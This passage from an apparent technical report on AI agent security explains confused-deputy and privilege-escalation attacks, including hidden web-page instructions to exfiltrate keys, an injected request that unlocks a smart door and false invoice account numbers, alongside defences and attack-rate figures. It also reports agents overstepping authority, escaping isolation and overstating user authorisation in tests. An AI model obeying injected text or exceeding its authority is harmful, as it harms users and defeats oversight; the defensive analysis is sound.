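Employees also build agents inside online services such as sales databases and project trackers. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. The data came from customers of Nudge Security, which sells security software and published the study itself. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses its creator's access key, a connection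 shared by a team, or an OAuth grant, which an employee creates by clicking "allow" so that one service can act in another on their behalf.

An agent that a sales manager builds this way can access whatever the manager can. The logs record the agent's actions under the manager's name, which makes it hard to establish who did what. The data come from actual systems rather than a questionnaire, but Nudge's customers may not be typical, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

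The survey in Zorz's article covers 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Illumio probably paid for it, since the article's commentary on the results comes from Nandakumara. Seventy per cent of respondents said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the lowest-ranked option. About a quarter also reported that, in the past year, AI had reached data it should not have seen. These incidents show that excess access is common, but Zorz does not say how many involved an agent using an employee's permissions, so it is unclear how much of that access is inherited.

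## The confused deputy problem

Jordan's Trojan horse was a program that misused the permissions of the person running it. Conversely, a user can sometimes get a program to do things that the program is allowed to do but the user is not. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem. The program is a deputy because it acts for someone else, and it is confused because it cannot separate the permissions it holds for different purposes.

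### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's story took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, though he changed some inessential details. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and, if they wanted debugging output, give it the name of a file to write that output to.

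Tymshare's programmers also wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. They gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called `(SYSX)BILL`. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

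Hardy considers and rejects several checks that the compiler could have made on the file name. It could have refused to write to other directories, but customers found it useful to send output there. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not even exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could have refused `(SYSX)BILL` specifically, but somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when it was written and became unsafe when the programmers added the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

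Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. Customers lent it their own permissions by running it, and Tymshare gave it the license. The compiler should have used the license to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name and an operation, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

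Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler chose the customer's, the request to open `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not cover the system's permissions for things other than files. Hardy concluded that the customer should instead give the compiler a capability for the output file.

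### What makes a deputy confused

In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) formally defines the problem by four conditions. The user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result.

This definition alone is too broad because it covers a lot of ordinary work. For example, a payment gateway moves money through the banking system at the request of a customer who has no direct access to that system. Gallo therefore also asks whether the requester was entitled to cause the result. The gateway's customer was entitled to have the payment made, but Tymshare's customer was not entitled to have the billing file overwritten. Gallo also excludes a deputy's own housekeeping, such as the compiler's writes to its statistics file, because the customer does not choose that file.

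Combining this with Hardy's explanation gives four conditions for a confused deputy:

- The requester is not entitled to cause the effect, either directly or through the deputy.
- The deputy has a permission that allows the effect, which it holds for some other purpose.
- The requester chooses the target, for example by giving a file name.
- The system checks only whether the deputy has permission, and not for whom the deputy is using it.

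The problem can arise even when the deputy has no bug and the requester isn't malicious. Hardy never says whether the customer meant any harm.

### The salary query and the malicious web page

Researchers who write about agents use "confused deputy" for two different attacks, and the defence that works against one fails against the other.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker is the agent's own user. An employee asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The agent can access the personnel database because it also performs administrative tasks, but the employee cannot, so the set of permitted accesses *R* contains (agent, database) but not (user, database). If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues explain that it should use the user's permissions instead of its own.

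*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the victim is the agent's own user. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page whose hidden metadata contains an instruction to send the user's access key to an attacker's server. The agent can comply because it can read the key and use the network. In 480 runs with a small 7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time. Lan and colleagues had placed the key directly in the model's context and left the page's text unfiltered, so the attack might succeed less often against a better-protected agent.

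*DelegateGuard* (2026) and Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also use "confused deputy" for attacks like the one on the web page. Siu and colleagues instead classify such an attack as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's task.

The table compares both attacks with Hardy's compiler.

| | Compiler | Salary query | Malicious web page |
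|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | A customer | An employee | The page's author |
| Is the deputy supposed to serve this person? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the requester chooses | The output file | The records | The data and the destination |
| Whose authority the deputy misuses | Its own | Its own | The user's |
| Do the user's own permissions allow the action? | No | No | Yes |

The salary query meets all four conditions. The web page meets them only if its author counts as a requester, even though nobody asked the agent to take requests from that person. The attack also doesn't require two sources of authority, since an agent with only its user's permissions can still send the key to the attacker.

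Tymshare's fix, checking the request against the user's permissions, would stop the salary query but not the web page attack, because users are allowed to send their own keys anywhere. Lan and colleagues say that in the classical problem it is ambiguous which principal the deputy is serving, whereas here it is ambiguous what the principal intended.

One response is to treat the author of any text as a requester. David C's NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that has read a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger may do, which excludes reading the user's key.

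David C also calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so once the new system call existed, a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model doesn't separate the user's request from the web page in this way. David C thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but may never fully fix the problem in a language model, so he advises them to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do.

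### A search agent and a smart lock

Confused deputies also occur between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Language models are prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

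*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates such an attack in a smart home. The home runs AIOS-AutoGen, in which every agent's messages go to all the others. One agent controls the locks and has an `UnlockDoor` tool. The homeowner then installs a third-party web browser application, which includes a search agent that has a search tool but no access to the locks.

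The search agent has standing instructions, hidden from the homeowner, to ask for the front door to be unlocked before it searches. When the homeowner next searches the web, the search agent sends all the agents a message asking for help unlocking the front door. The smart-lock agent receives the message and calls `UnlockDoor`.

The attack does not require a malicious agent. The researchers got the same result with a benign search agent by hiding the instruction in the content it retrieved. They also carried out proof-of-concept attacks on standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly, so the attack does not require a broadcast either.

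The smart-lock case combines features of the salary query and the web page. The search agent lacks a permission that the smart-lock agent has, just as the employee lacked access to the database. But the homeowner, for whom both agents work, is allowed to open the door, so a runtime that checked only the homeowner's permissions would still unlock it. The runtime must also check whether the search agent may cause the door to open, which requires reliably identifying the agent that sent the message. Some runtimes cannot guarantee this, as the false label in Codex CLI showed.

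### How the payer becomes the deputy

In the invoice example, the payer is the deputy. The attacker cannot call `pay`, but the payer can, and it gets the false account number from the email through the reader's report.

The attacker does not need to give an instruction. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists Rajani, Garg and Rezk classified confused deputy attacks. In what they call a value attack, the attacker controls only a value that the deputy later writes somewhere important. Here the payer makes the payment the user wanted, but the attacker controls the account number.

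*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports a similar attack on CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans all the tool calls from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence the plan. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned but gave the attacker access to the door.

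Checking the user's permissions before the payer pays would not stop the theft if the user is allowed to pay anyone. Reducing the payer's privileges to those of the email's author would stop it, but would also block the real payment, because the sender of a genuine invoice isn't allowed to spend the company's money either. The runtime therefore has to check the account number in the call against the company's own record.

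A task that involves no payment is easier to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment, and the main agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so it pays. The runtime could prevent this by refusing every payment during the task, whereas in the earlier invoice example it has to allow one payment and refuse another that differs only in the account number.

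### Choosing an agent's tools and checking its calls

A developer can limit which tools an agent can call (tool exposure) and whether it may make a particular call with particular values (per-call authorisation). The access matrix for the invoice example covers only tool exposure, so it allows the payer to pay the attacker.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether three widely available agent-building toolkits provide both. The "capability gates" of the title control which tools are exposed and are unrelated to capabilities in Hardy's sense. Using pinned versions of the public source code, Mellafe Zuvic audited what happens between the model's output and the tool's execution.

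LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model names, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run the tool. Developers can require a person to approve the call, but by default neither checks the argument values against a policy. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then calls it with the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets developers restrict the available actions and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and other values the model supplies.

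All three toolkits therefore control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in each call are authorised. Checking the format of the arguments does not fill this gap, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a security bug, because the toolkits leave authorisation to the developer. The audit could not cover any checks that Stripe makes on its own servers.

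Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached a similar conclusion. They ran scripted attacks through LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three toolkits restricted a hijacked agent's calls by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because it limits each access token to one server, but it does not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap. However, their result for LangGraph agrees with the audit by Mellafe Zuvic, who has no stated connection to the company.

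The missing check matters only if models attempt unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models in which the injected text presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which companies might use for large volumes of work, attempted the action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These figures measure attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the averages have no confidence intervals. Individual results ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted the action, to GPT-4o mini, which attempted it in every trial.

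The wording of the injection also had a large effect. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the injection was a crude demand, and in 45.9% when it made the action look like part of the task. A model that ignores crude injections may therefore still accept a false account number in an ordinary-looking invoice.

### ScopeGate's five checks

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's own program for authorising each call. It sits between the model and the tools, and no language model takes part in its decisions. For the payer in the invoice example, its five checks would work as follows:

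1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. The payer's policy would list `read_suppliers` and `pay`, so ScopeGate would refuse a call to any other tool.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument must have an approved value. The only approved account would be the one in the company's record for supplier 17, so the attacker's account would fail here.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit, which is 500 euros.
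4. Idempotency: the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The key must come from a trusted source and not from the model.
5. Default deny: the call goes ahead only if it passes all the other checks. If an error occurs during a check, ScopeGate refuses the call.

The toolkits lack the second check, which works only if the approved values come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to exclude even indirect influence by a model on those values, at any stage. For example, if another agent updates the supplier records from incoming emails, the attacker could first send a notice that supplier 17 has changed banks, and then an invoice with the new account number. ScopeGate would approve the payment because the number matches the record.

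The checks also apply to each call separately and keep no running total, so the payer could pay supplier 17 twice, with a different key each time, and both payments would pass.

Mellafe Zuvic first demonstrated the difference with real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant account. A fixed output, used in place of a compromised model, contained a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain executed the call, but ScopeGate blocked it at the second check.

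In a second test, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. These included account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, values of the wrong type, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing keys. An earlier version had let through a call with the amount "NaN" ("not a number") because it refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, and any such comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range.

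In a third test, the language model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These zeros are unsurprising, because persuasive text cannot change whether an account number is on the approved list. The tests were mainly a search for programming mistakes such as the NaN error. They provide little evidence about whether a company could write correct policies for hundreds of tools. They also included only ten legitimate calls, too few to show how often such policies would block legitimate work. One person wrote the program, the attacks and the tests, and all payments were simulated. The paired comparisons of wording used single exchanges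 rather than long tasks.

ScopeGate's tests did not cover requests that pass through several agents. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check in a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigned each task, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the proposed action, and an executor carried it out on a database of emails. The chain ran the full set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

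In one attack, a program that forged approvals replaced the validator. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When the system also required a signed token for each task and compared each action with a separate policy, the executor carried out no unsafe actions, although the validator still approved all of them.

The policy alone stopped every unsafe action in this test, while signed tokens alone stopped none, because the attacker had the signing key and could produce valid tokens. In the invoice example, a signed message from the coordinator would likewise prove who had forwarded the account number, but not that the account belonged to supplier 17. Safin and colleagues wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the policy agreed with their own safety labels in all 60 cases. Their result therefore shows that a correct policy can contain a compromised agent, but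 the test did not measure how hard such a policy is to write.

In another test, a forged approval was hidden in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the token and the policy, but it caused the validator to reject 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding another model to remove forged approvals before they reached the validator reduced this to 7%.

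## Prompt injection as privilege escalation

In the confused deputy problem, a program misuses its permissions. Security researchers also describe such attacks from the attacker's side as privilege escalation, in which someone gains or uses permissions beyond those they were meant to have. Prompt injection against agents is therefore a problem of permissions as well as of how models process text.

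### Escalation in ordinary systems

An attacker with an ordinary account on a Unix-like machine may exploit a bug in a program or in the kernel. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* distinguishes horizontal escalation, in which the attacker reaches another user's resources, from vertical escalation, in which the attacker gains the powers of root, the administrator account.

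Privilege escalation on Android can also involve two apps. In a confused deputy attack, an app without permission to see the phone's location might get it through the settings app. In collusion, two apps each stay within their own permissions but together do something neither could do alone. For example, an app that can read the user's Gmail credentials can pass them to an app that can use the internet, which sends them out.

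All of these have counterparts among agents. Pirch and colleagues demonstrated horizontal escalation when they got agents to disclose another user's data. A guest escalates vertically by getting a smart-home agent to open a door that only the owner may open. Collusion is possible in the invoice system even with the narrow access matrix, because the reader can read the mailbox and the messenger can send mail. If one malicious email influences both agents, they could forward the mailbox to a stranger using only calls that the matrix allows.

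### The argument for treating injection as escalation

Applied to the invoice system, the argument has four premises:

1. The attacker may not call `pay`.
2. An agent may call `pay`.
3. The attacker can put text where that agent will read it.
4. The agent does what the text tells it to do.

It follows that the attacker can cause a payment, and so in effect holds the agent's permission.

The access matrix determines whether the first two premises hold. The third holds for almost any agent that reads email or web pages, whether directly or through another agent's report. The fourth holds only sometimes, since models often ignore injected instructions.

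The qualifier "in effect" is also needed because the attacker has less control over a permission than someone who holds it. A holder can use the permission at any time, but the attacker can act only when the agent is running, and only through a model that may refuse or do something else. But a value attack, such as the false account number, doesn't need the fourth premise, because the attacker's text only has to influence the call.

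A defender can try to make any of the premises false. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails makes the fourth less likely to hold, and access control makes the second false for every agent that doesn't need `pay`.

### Two definitions

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) attributes the escalation to the movement of data. Most agents run as a single principal with access to all their tools, and everything in the context can influence the next action. An attacker's data therefore gains the agent's privilege once it enters the context.

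They divide the attacks by what the attacker supplies. In a prompt injection, the text contains an instruction to the agent, such as to delete the user's files. In what they call a data injection, the text contains no such instruction but causes harm when the agent uses it for the user's own task. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a news summary to a colleague, and the agent copies a phishing link from a fake article into the email. Or the user might ask the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake one that installs malware. The fake article affects only the contents of a tool call, whereas the fake guide determines which calls the agent makes.

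*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* instead compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Let *q* be the request and *M*(*q*) the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action *τ* is either a tool call, written (*agent*, *tool*, *arguments*), or a message, written (*sender*, *recipient*, *text*). If *Act*(*a*, *i*) is the set of actions that agent *a* outputs at step *i*, then privilege escalation occurs when

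∃ *i*, *a*, *τ* ∈ *Act*(*a*, *i*) such that *τ* ∉ *M*(*q*).

In words, escalation occurs when some agent at some step takes an action that the request did not require. An action includes its arguments, so paying 480 euros to supplier 17 and paying 480 euros to the attacker are different actions, and only the first is in *M*(*q*). An action also includes the contents of any message sent, so under this definition the reader escalates when it sends on the false account number, before any agent calls `pay`.

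The paper derives five attack routes by going through every kind of input and action in its model. The examples here come from the invoice system.

1. Direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user types the request. An employee who may only look up invoices tells the system to pay one.
2. Indirect prompt injection through a tool's result, such as the attacker's email.
3. Poisoning of a database that the agent searches for background information. The attacker plants a notice in the company's archive that supplier 17 has changed banks.
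4. A message from one agent that gets another to misuse its permissions, as in the smart-lock case.
5. An unauthorised tool call by an untrusted third-party agent. A downloaded messenger agent mails the company's correspondence to its maker.

The last of these needs no injected text, since the agent's own developer is the attacker. The definition therefore covers more than prompt injection.

The researchers tried several attack routes in a simulated smart home, where guests may leave messages but only the owner may have the front door opened. In one test, they placed a guest's instruction to open the door in the same context as a harmless request from the owner. The attack often remained feasible against a model trained specifically to resist injections. In another test, they poisoned a database used by IsolateGPT, a system that keeps each tool in a separate compartment and flags calls that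 depart from its plan. The compartment that handled intermediate steps lacked detailed permission checks, so when the planted text reached it, the compartment opened the door without raising a flag. These individual cases show that the routes exist but provide little evidence of how often they work.

Nobody knows *M*(*q*) in advance, which is the obvious objection to this definition. The researchers accept this and call the set "oracle-defined", meaning that it assumes a source that always knows the right answer. A runtime has no such source, only the request to pay supplier 17 and a proposed call, and it has to decide whether to allow the call without a list of those that will turn out to be necessary.

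A task may have more than one minimal set. The payer could look up supplier 17 by name or by number, and the reader could word its report in many ways. Two plans can finish the same job while disclosing different things, as Zhou and Zhang's example of the hosted report service showed. Taken literally, the formula also makes a harmless second lookup of the same supplier an escalation, because the task needed only one.

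The definition is still useful for judging an agent's actions afterwards, or for scoring a test whose designers wrote down the correct actions, but it cannot serve directly as an access rule. The researchers' own defence, SEAgent, relies on labels and information-flow rules and does not compute *M*(*q*).

### Cases that separate the definitions

| Case | Does untrusted data gain the agent's privilege? | Is an action outside the minimal set? |
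|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes only the account number | Yes | Yes |
| The agent oversteps and there is no attacker | No | Yes |
| The user tells the agent to follow a web page, which is malicious | Yes | Depends on whether the request or the intent sets the minimum |
| The user asks for records that the user may not see | No | No |

Both definitions count the false account number as escalation, although the access matrix allows the call.

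The definitions differ on cases where an agent exceeds its task without any attacker. This happened during security tests in 2026. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and that in ten runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The sandbox allowed more than the task did, so the agents did not have to escape it. In an incident OpenAI reported in August, models bypassed the controls isolating them and reached other organisations' systems.

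Bhushan calls the OpenAI incident a failure of containment and the Institute's a failure of authority. A failure of containment is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, because the agent reaches something the controls were meant to block. In a failure of authority, every action passes the access check, so an administrator would find no violation of the access matrix.

Kim and colleagues' definition does not cover either incident as described, because no attacker's data gained privileges. The minimal-set formula covers both, but *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* excludes them from its scope by assuming that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. That assumption made the work manageable, but it is now hard to defend as a description of how agents behave.

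Models also differ greatly in how often they overstep. OpenAI built a test, informed by its incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal use, the model worked around restrictions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

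A user can ask for too much. For example, a request to find an installation guide and follow it gives control to whoever wrote the guide. Kim and colleagues treat this as escalation if an attacker wrote the guide. Under the minimal-set definition, it depends on whether the set is minimal for the literal request or for the user's intention to install a genuine program. The guide's malicious commands fall within the literal request but outside that intention.

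The other way is to ask for something the user has no right to, as when the employee asked for everyone's salaries. Neither definition covers this case. Kim and colleagues treat the user as the victim and trust whatever the user types. In the minimal-set formula, the database query is necessary to fulfil the request, so it belongs to *M*(*q*) and does not count as escalation. This seems inconsistent with including malicious users among the five routes. The formula should also count an action as escalation if it lies outside what the user may cause.

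### Message roles as privilege levels

Model developers have their own kind of privilege level, which applies to instructions. The runtime gives the model its context as a series of messages, each with a role. System messages contain the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain requests, and tool messages contain results. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, order the levels as

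tool < user < system.

OpenAI's published rules for its models give tool results no authority to issue instructions by default, and Anthropic describes a similar but less strict ordering of authority. Developers train models to follow the source with more authority when instructions conflict. For example, the model should treat "pay this invoice today" as a request if the user types it, but as part of the email if it appears in one that `read_inbox` returns.

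Viewed as privilege escalation, a successful prompt injection raises text from the tool level to the user or system level. Unlike a processor's privilege levels, these levels work only if the model follows them. They also determine which instructions take priority, but not which facts are reliable. An agent paying an invoice is supposed to use information from it, so the invoice's low level is not a reason to reject the account number.

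The runtime must also attach the right role to text. He et al. found that delegation to a sub-agent can lose the record of where text came from and so raise the text's privilege level.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues built a defence, Prompt Flow Integrity, that does not depend on the model respecting these levels. It splits an agent in two. The trusted agent has the user's full permissions but never sees untrusted data unless the user approves it. The untrusted agent reads that data but by default has no tools. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

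1. The trusted agent receives the user's request and calls `read_inbox`.
2. Ordinary software stores the email elsewhere and shows the trusted agent only an identifier, such as `#DATA0`.
3. The trusted agent asks an untrusted agent to extract the account number and the amount from `#DATA0`. The answers come back as two more identifiers, `#DATA1` and `#DATA2`.
4. The trusted agent calls `pay` with those identifiers. Before the software replaces them with the real values, it detects that untrusted data is about to enter a privileged operation.
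5. It shows the user the values, where they came from and what they would be used for, and the user allows or refuses the call.

Instructions hidden in the email can at most corrupt the untrusted agent's answer. The trusted agent cannot obey them because it never reads them.

Some tasks require the trusted agent to act on untrusted text, as with the installation guide. The agent can ask to receive the text as instructions, but only the user can approve the request. The developer or the user can also mark a source as trusted. If they mark the company's supplier records as trusted and the trusted agent takes the account number from there, the number raises no alert. The amount would still raise one, because it comes from the invoice.

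The researchers tested the design with four models from 2024 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and on shell tasks adapted from the AgentBench benchmark. They added attacks that supply false data. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks in which an attack succeeded against an ordinary agent.

| Model | Injected instructions | False data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 45% |
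| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 38% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted injected instructions best of the four models, but false data succeeded against it three times as often as injected instructions did. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data evidently does not train it to check whether the data is true.

With Prompt Flow Integrity, the attack success rate was zero for every model, on both benchmarks and for both kinds of attack. This result depends on the scoring method, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system warned the user, who might then refuse. An agent that asks for approval before every tool call also scored zero, but Prompt Flow Integrity reduced the number of warnings per task from 4.1 to 1.5 on AgentDojo and from 1.8 to 1.1 on the shell tasks.

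Like other approval requests, these warnings help only if users read them, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users lack the expertise to judge them or will approve them for convenience. The researchers report no false alarms, but only because they define any use of untrusted data in a privileged operation as unsafe. The amount on a genuine invoice would set off an alert, and that alert would count as correct. A user who sees such alerts every day may choose "trust always", and the next false invoice from the same source could then pass without a warning.

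With the defence, the share of tasks that the agent completed without a successful attack rose from 28% to 56% on AgentDojo, and from 3% to 68% on the shell tasks. The number of alerts per task suggests that there were only 19 shell tasks, so the second figure is less precise than it looks. The defence also made AgentDojo tasks take 63% longer and use 91% more tokens, while shell tasks took about three times as long. The models failed some tasks that they had completed without it, mostly because they used the identifiers wrongly or asked the untrusted agent poorly framed questions. Newer models would probably do better at this, but the tests do not establish it.

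### Where the comparison fails

In an ordinary privilege escalation, the attacker typically gains the ability to run programs as another user or as root. A prompt injection gives the attacker no new account and leaves the access matrix unchanged, so no right has leaked in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's sense. If the injected agent makes a false payment, an administrator who reviews permissions afterwards will find nothing to revoke from the attacker and can only reduce what the agent may do. The exception is an agent that can grant access. A smart-home agent that adds an attacker to the list of people allowed through the front door changes the matrix, and the attacker keeps that permission after the agent has stopped.

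Prompt injection also lacks a definitive fix. A kernel patch fixes a bug on every machine that installs the patch. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual defense against injection, separating instructions from data, cannot do the same. It misses attacks that manipulate the context of a task and makes agents behave worse when they should act on what they read. They propose judging each flow of information by the norms of its setting, an idea from privacy theory.

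An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula would give 86% after only ten attempts, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks evidently kept failing in some situations, but in most, at least one eventually succeeded.

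Attack success rates have since fallen for the best models. The security company Gray Swan tests models with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked against many models. Anthropic published the following results in September 2026. Each figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
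| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's own tests, which are not comparable with Gray Swan's, also found low rates for single attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time in August. Attacks hidden in material from tools succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across the three GPT-5.6 models.

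Both companies have released newer models since those tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. But even a 0.1% success rate is not negligible for an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat. Someone who sent the same false invoice to a thousand companies' agents could expect about one to comply.

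Attackers who adapt to their target succeed much more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. When it attacked Fable 5.1 as users receive it, but without the filters that inspect tool results for injections, 57% of attempts succeeded and it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the filters, 13% succeeded, but it still broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because a real attacker would rarely be able to practise on the target or try so often.

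Every successful attack in the unfiltered test occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. A separate safety filter routes requests to that model when they appear to involve hacking, and Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The agent had the same permissions whichever model answered, so the older model's weakness exposed everything the agent was allowed to do.

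## Role-based access control, and permissions set for each task

An agent that follows an injected instruction can do whatever its permissions allow, so the damage depends on who sets those permissions and how narrowly. Under discretionary access control, the owner of each resource decides who can use it. Under role-based access control, the organisation attaches permissions to roles and gives people access by assigning them a role.

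### Users, roles and permissions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued in *Role-Based Access Controls* that discretionary control suits few companies, because employees work with data the company owns. An employee's job determines what he or she may do with that data. A doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but may not pass that permission on to a nurse.

Their model has three rules:

1. A subject can act only if it has an active role.
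2. The organisation must have authorised the subject to take that role.
3. The subject can carry out a transaction only if its active role includes that transaction.

A transaction is a procedure together with the data it works on, so "read the savings file" is a transaction but "read" is not. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a bank teller records deposits and a supervisor corrects errors. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, and they differ only in which procedure they may run. A role sets only an upper limit on permissions, so the bank may give a trainee the supervisor role and still restrict what the trainee can do.

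Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, put the model into a more general form. It has a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R* and a set of permissions *P*, connected by two relations:

- User assignment, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, records which users have which roles.
- Permission assignment, *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, records which permissions belong to which roles.

A user works in sessions. Each session *s* belongs to one user and has a set of active roles, *roles*(*s*), chosen from the roles that *UA* gives that user. The session's permissions are

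{ *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* ∈ *roles*(*s*) }.

When someone changes jobs, an administrator changes a few pairs in *UA* and leaves *PA* alone. The administrator can also easily check what a role can do. On Unix, an administrator can quickly list a group's members, but generally has to search the whole file system to find out what the group can access. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, a proposal by Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn became an industry standard in 2004.

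### Giving roles to a team of agents

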